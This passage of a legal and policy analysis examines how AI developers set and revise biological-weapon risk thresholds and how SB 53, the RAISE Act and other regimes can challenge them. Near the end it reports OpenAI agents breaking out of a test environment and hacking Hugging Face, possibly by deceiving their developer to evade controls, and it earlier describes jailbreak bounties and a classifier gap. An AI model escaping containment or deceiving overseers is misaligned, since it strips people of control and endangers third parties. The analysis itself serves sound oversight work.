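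The lawyer could add that misuse is not just theoretical. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including biological misuse. Anthropic's wording has also come close to the statute's other word. In February, citing preliminary analysis by GovAI, it wrote that AI "could materially increase the likelihood" of chemical and biological attacks, though it stressed how uncertain current methods are.

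The developer's best reply is that the companies cannot rule out that a model has an ability, whereas the law concerns a risk. Anthropic adds safeguards unless it can show that a model is far enough below the threshold, but an attorney general who sued over a false statement would normally have to show that the risk was real.

Treating every precautionary classification as an admission would also discourage caution, because a cautious company would be in a worse legal position than one that ran fewer tests and expressed no doubts. A court that wanted to promote transparency would have good reason to avoid that result.

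Doubt about whether a model has a dangerous ability lowers the estimated risk but does not remove it. Suppose a developer believes there is a 20% chance that its model has the ability, and that, if it does, it would lead to one extra mass-casualty attack every 20 years, even with safeguards. The overall estimate is then one extra attack every 100 years, or about 1% a year. The statute does not specify whether a risk of that size is material.

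A company that says it "cannot rule out" a danger therefore concedes most of what "foreseeable" requires, since it can hardly call the danger unforeseeable after publishing a policy about it, testing for it and building filters against it. It can still argue that the danger is too small to be "material", and for a model that might have crossed CB-1, that argument depends mainly on the safeguards.

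### The risk that remains after safeguards

Anthropic argued in February that a jailbreak that works only briefly or makes the answers worse should be of little use to a novice, because it expects a novice to need substantial help from the model over weeks or months. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across the whole subject. At the time, more than 100 people a month had been looking for one, and Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known jailbreak of this kind since its screening classifiers went live in May 2025.

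Anthropic thought this was enough to show that individuals and small teams would not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. If that is right, and the same safeguards work against smaller attacks, the remaining risk could well be below the statutory threshold even for a model that has crossed CB-1. This argument is more directly relevant to the legal question than any capability score.

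The argument has weak points, several of which Anthropic acknowledged. The company wasn't sure that a novice would need months of help rather than one good plan, and it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers reported privately. Some customers, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company, are also exempt from the classifiers because legitimate research overlaps with the blocked subjects. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how sophisticated attackers exploit this overlap by making dangerous work look like ordinary research.

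A worse problem already existed in February, and the company's report did not account for it. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and talk to Anthropic's models, and the same setting turned off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many vendors could not have screened out even the kind of attacker that CB-1 describes.

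Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is good evidence that nobody got serious help, although it relied on one model to find the suspicious conversations. It's weaker evidence of how great the risk was beforehand. If a company gives 50,000 poorly screened people an unfiltered model without keeping a record it could easily check, its safeguard is much less reliable than it thought. Contractor work also falls within the statute's "development" and "use", so a developer can't assess only the public product.

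Anthropic drew a similar conclusion and raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It now thinks other unknown problems of this kind are more likely. The discovery of a hole in the safeguards prompted the change, without any new test of what the models could do, so capability scores alone would have given no reason to change the rating.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic published the February rating, so the correction raises the question of whether that rating was a false statement about catastrophic risk. Anthropic could point to its footnote on the term's meaning, or rely on the exemption for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Good faith would be fairly easy to show if the people who wrote the report did not know about the gap. Reasonableness might be harder to show, because the attorney general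 could ask why nobody had checked a platform that tens of thousands of people were using.

For a developer, conceding some risk is much safer than denying it. SB 53 does not forbid a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk, so a concession breaks no rule by itself, while a denial could turn out to be false. Anthropic's phrase "low but not negligible" fits this incentive, though it may also be exactly what Anthropic believes. A risk can be more than negligible without being material, so Anthropic can use the phrase without deciding whether the risk from its models is material under the statute.

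## Who can change or challenge a developer's threshold

A developer can bring a model under a threshold by rewriting the threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, without needing any government agency's agreement. It judged Claude Opus 4.8 by the new wording, after judging Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 by the old wording.

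### The revision of CB-2 in May 2026

The old wording appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). The new wording took effect on 26 May in version 3.3.

| Element | Old CB-2 | New CB-2 | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of help | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts | Higher |
| Who gets it | Threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team | Unclear, since a stronger team needs less help but can also do more alone |
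| What the help achieves | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | The whole process from design to deployment | Probably higher |
| Possible harm | "Far beyond" catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Lower |
| Baseline | None stated | The best AI models of 2023 | Lower, if testers would otherwise have used a later baseline |

Anthropic says in its changelog that it revised the threshold to fit the threat better. It calls the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" in the system card for Opus 4.8, and adds that its past arguments that a model did not cross the old threshold would also work for the new one.

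Anthropic's reassurance doesn't show that the threshold stayed the same. If the new threshold is harder to cross, any model that fell short of the old one will also fall short of the new one. It would be more useful to know whether a model that falls short of the new threshold would also have fallen short of the old one, which Anthropic's statement doesn't address.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, says the new CB-2 threshold is "strictly harder" to cross and that the change weakens the policy. "Strictly" goes too far, because the new threshold requires less harm. A model that enables a team to make a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 by replacing a missing specialist would cross the new threshold but not the old one. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team's work on something far worse, but can't replace a specialist, would cross only the old one.

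The threshold probably did rise in practice, because actual decisions have depended on the kind of help a model could give. Anthropic cleared Mythos Preview because of the model's limits in scientific reasoning and strategic judgement, not because the possible weapons were too small. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic was uncertain how much the model might accelerate attackers who already had expertise. That uncertainty would have mattered under the old wording, since acceleration can be significant help, but it matters much less under the new wording. The Next Web reported that by August Anthropic thought its models might give the relevant attackers significant uplift without crossing the new CB-2 threshold.

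thezvi also doubts that the lack of a leading specialist is the only barrier that matters. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success. The chance of completing all ten is about 11%. If a model raises nine of them to 90% and does nothing for the step that needs the specialist, the chance rises to about 31%. The model has nearly tripled the team's chance of success without replacing anyone. Anthropic's wording makes sense if the specialist's step is close to impossible without the specialist, since help with the other nine would then achieve little. The disagreement is therefore partly about how weapons projects fail, and neither side has much public evidence on that.

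Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that can appoint some of the directors. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but it does not review "substantive outcomes". The firm could confirm that the board had approved the new CB-2 threshold but would not assess whether it was too high.

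Anthropic also plans to seek public outside reviews of its risk reports, in which reviewers can dispute its main claims. It requires a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model crossing CB-2 is not enough to require a review.

Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its voluntary policy online and published a marked-up comparison with version 3.3, so outsiders can at least see what changed. Zhu found that Anthropic has not done the same for its compliance framework.

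### OpenAI's provision about its rivals

A developer can also keep its threshold but relax the safeguards it requires once a model crosses it. OpenAI's April 2025 announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, allows for this if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". A model rated High would keep that rating, but OpenAI could adjust the required safeguards.

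OpenAI set four conditions for making an adjustment. It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective", which presumably means more protective than a rival developer's.

A reasonable argument for the provision is that if anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's unguarded model, strict filters on OpenAI's model stop few attackers but still block some requests from legitimate biologists.

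The condition about overall risk gets easier to meet as the rival's safeguards get worse. Suppose 100 people a year want a model's help with a weapon, and the rival's model would help all of them. OpenAI could relax its filters and truthfully say that the number of people getting help had barely changed. A third company could then do the same. After that, withdrawing the rival's model would no longer solve the problem, because the 100 people could use either of the other two.

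OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Outsiders could easily check only the public acknowledgement.

### Notice of changes under SB 53

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time. If the change is a "material modification", the developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. New York's amended RAISE Act has the same rule, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

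The deadline is counted from the date of the change, so the public can learn of a new threshold after the developer has used it. If a company raises its biological threshold on 1 March and on 5 March releases a model that would have crossed the old one, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment by 5 March but has until 31 March to publish and explain the new threshold. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on this point, because the company promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect.

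SB 53 doesn't define "material", so a company that considered its new wording a clarification might argue that it had nothing to announce. The law also doesn't require a company to keep the old version online, mark the differences, or say which models would have crossed the old threshold.

A developer could restrict itself further by promising in its framework to raise a threshold only after an outside review, and the attorney general could enforce that promise. The framework must describe how the developer approaches updates, including "any criteria that trigger updates", but the developer can write that it will update the framework whenever it sees fit.

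The notice rule covers the "frontier AI framework", so it probably doesn't apply to a company's separate voluntary policy. Anthropic therefore probably didn't have to give legal notice when it rewrote CB-2 in its voluntary policy on 26 May. The duty would have arisen when it changed the corresponding tier in its compliance framework on 8 June.

SB 53's rule on false statements covers misleading claims about a developer's "management of catastrophic risk" in any document. If a company left a strict voluntary policy on its website while judging its models by a more lenient threshold, the attorney general could argue that the policy was misleading. The company could avoid this by announcing the more lenient threshold. SB 53 therefore discourages secret changes to a voluntary policy much more than open ones.

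### What regulators and auditors can do

California's attorney general can sue a developer that violates its own framework, but has no power under SB 53 to set or approve a threshold. A suit claiming only that a threshold is too high would probably fail.

Employees can tell the attorney general about a weak threshold. In the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose "a specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk, even if the company has followed its framework. A tester who thought a biological threshold was too high could therefore report a specific danger below that threshold. The attorney general would still need to find a violation before suing under SB 53. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's act has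 no whistleblower protections.

The Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish anonymised figures every year. SB 53 also lets it accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's. These powers do not let the office reject a threshold, and it cannot sue a developer for ignoring one.

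The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions of which models and companies the law covers. It cannot check whether a developer followed its own threshold. When recommending changes, the department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company meets the definition. SB 53 has no similar requirement for weapons thresholds, although verification would be at least as useful there.

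New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services has more scope to act. Large developers must pay towards its costs, so it could hire specialists without relying entirely on the general state budget. Morrison Foerster describes its rule-making power as broad and says it includes adding reporting and publication requirements. The office could probably make a company publish its baseline, its cut-off scores and its reasons for choosing them. It would have a weaker legal basis for imposing a lower threshold, because the act requires developers to describe the thresholds they use. New York's attorney general, not the office, would bring a case against a developer that broke its framework.

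Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can easily compare what a company did with what it promised in its framework. The auditor would need a separate standard to reject the threshold itself, and the definition that Illinois shares with California and New York doesn't provide one for chemical or biological capability. The first audits will therefore probably be better at finding violations of a framework than at identifying thresholds that are too weak.

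Under California's SB 813, an independent assessor could criticise a developer's threshold, but participation is voluntary, so a company with a very lax threshold could decline to take part.

The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to being able to reject a threshold, because it can find that a signatory of the EU Code of Practice has not adequately justified accepting a risk. Officials would have to argue each case on its evidence, but they could do more than check whether the company had followed its own document.

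### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. The Midas Project made the clearest public complaint that a developer had broken its own framework in February, about OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The complaint concerned cyber capability and misalignment, not weapons. It was possible only because OpenAI had written a demanding rule, so a company that promised less would be harder to challenge. No official finding on the complaint is known.

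California's main case against OpenAI also concerns cybersecurity. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the July attack in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

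California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) lists the claims as public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. His office describes the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents, and accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it ran its tests under strict controls while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

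OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

News reports of California's suit against OpenAI don't mention a claim under SB 53. The state's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support its case. But the L.A. Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes the alleged practices only as "unfair" or "fraudulent".

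SB 53 may also fit the incident badly. The reports mention no deaths or injuries, and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. The attack could still count as a critical safety incident if a model deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. But the law exempts deception in tests designed to provoke it, and the two sides would probably dispute the purpose of these tests.

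The nuisance and unfair competition claims are useful to the state because they do not depend on OpenAI's own thresholds. The state can argue that OpenAI's conduct endangered the public and that its assurances were deceptive, whatever its framework permitted. The possible remedies are also broader. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, but Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

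If the suit against OpenAI succeeds, a state could try the same approach against a company with a weak biological threshold. That case would probably be harder to prove before an attack, because the plaintiff in the OpenAI case can point to an actual intrusion. Waiting for an incident before suing would be much worse with biological weapons than with most cyberattacks.

The suit also shows how a company's own findings can be used against it. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. A finding that a model had crossed a biological threshold could support the same argument. That gives a company reason to protect such a model well, but also to set the threshold where fewer models will cross it.

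### Proposals for common thresholds

Anthropic (2026) proposed more outside control in a June policy paper, *Advanced AI Framework*. Developers would still write their own safety frameworks, but they would certify each year that they had followed them and publish risk reports at least every six months. They would also have to give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and to unredacted reports. The evaluator would publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's risk assessment.

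Anthropic's proposal includes several options for blocking dangerous models. In one, a government agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models if either the developer or the evaluator found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards. To guard against overreach, Anthropic suggests that the agency might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of the risk.

This would change the result for the hypothetical company whose threshold required nine in ten untrained people to succeed. Its threshold would stand, but an evaluator who saw 40% succeed could report a significant risk, and the agency could then act. Without that finding, the agency could not act on the risk under this option, even if its own scientists thought the model was dangerous.

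Anthropic warns that companies might look for the most generous evaluator, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to companies. It also concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. Even honest evaluators could disagree, since the proposal doesn't specify how large a "significant" risk is. If one evaluator objected at a 20% success rate and another at 50%, a company's result would depend on which one it was assigned.

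The proposal also covers weapons more narrowly than the state laws do. It recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, but its testing duties cover only biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control and automated research, so a developer would not have to test for chemical, radiological or nuclear risks.

Anthropic writes in its voluntary policy that the best long-run approach is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to set the standards. A binding common threshold would remove the main reason for OpenAI's provision about rivals, because a rival without adequate safeguards would be breaking the law.

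The main objection to a government threshold is that officials could get it wrong for every company at once and be slow to correct it. If an agency had adopted the old CB-2 threshold in April 2026, Anthropic would have needed permission to raise the standard of help a month later. But the old threshold also did not cover weapons about as deadly as COVID-19, and Anthropic's correction of that omission would have had to wait too.

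The Trump administration prefers to leave control with the companies. In September, six technology leaders, including those of Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed voluntary standards that commit their companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Companies can adapt internal controls quickly, but a voluntary standard gives outsiders no power to reject a weak threshold. Florida's attorney general, by contrast, has asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

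A smaller reform would let developers keep setting their own thresholds but make changes easier to judge. thezvi hoped that Anthropic would explicitly disclose if Opus 4.8 had crossed the old CB-2 threshold but not the new one, though he did not think this had happened. A regulator could require developers to report results against both the old and new thresholds for a year after any revision. New York's office could probably adopt such a rule, since it would only add to what developers must report. The rule wouldn't stop a company from raising its threshold, but it would show which models stayed below the threshold only because of the change.
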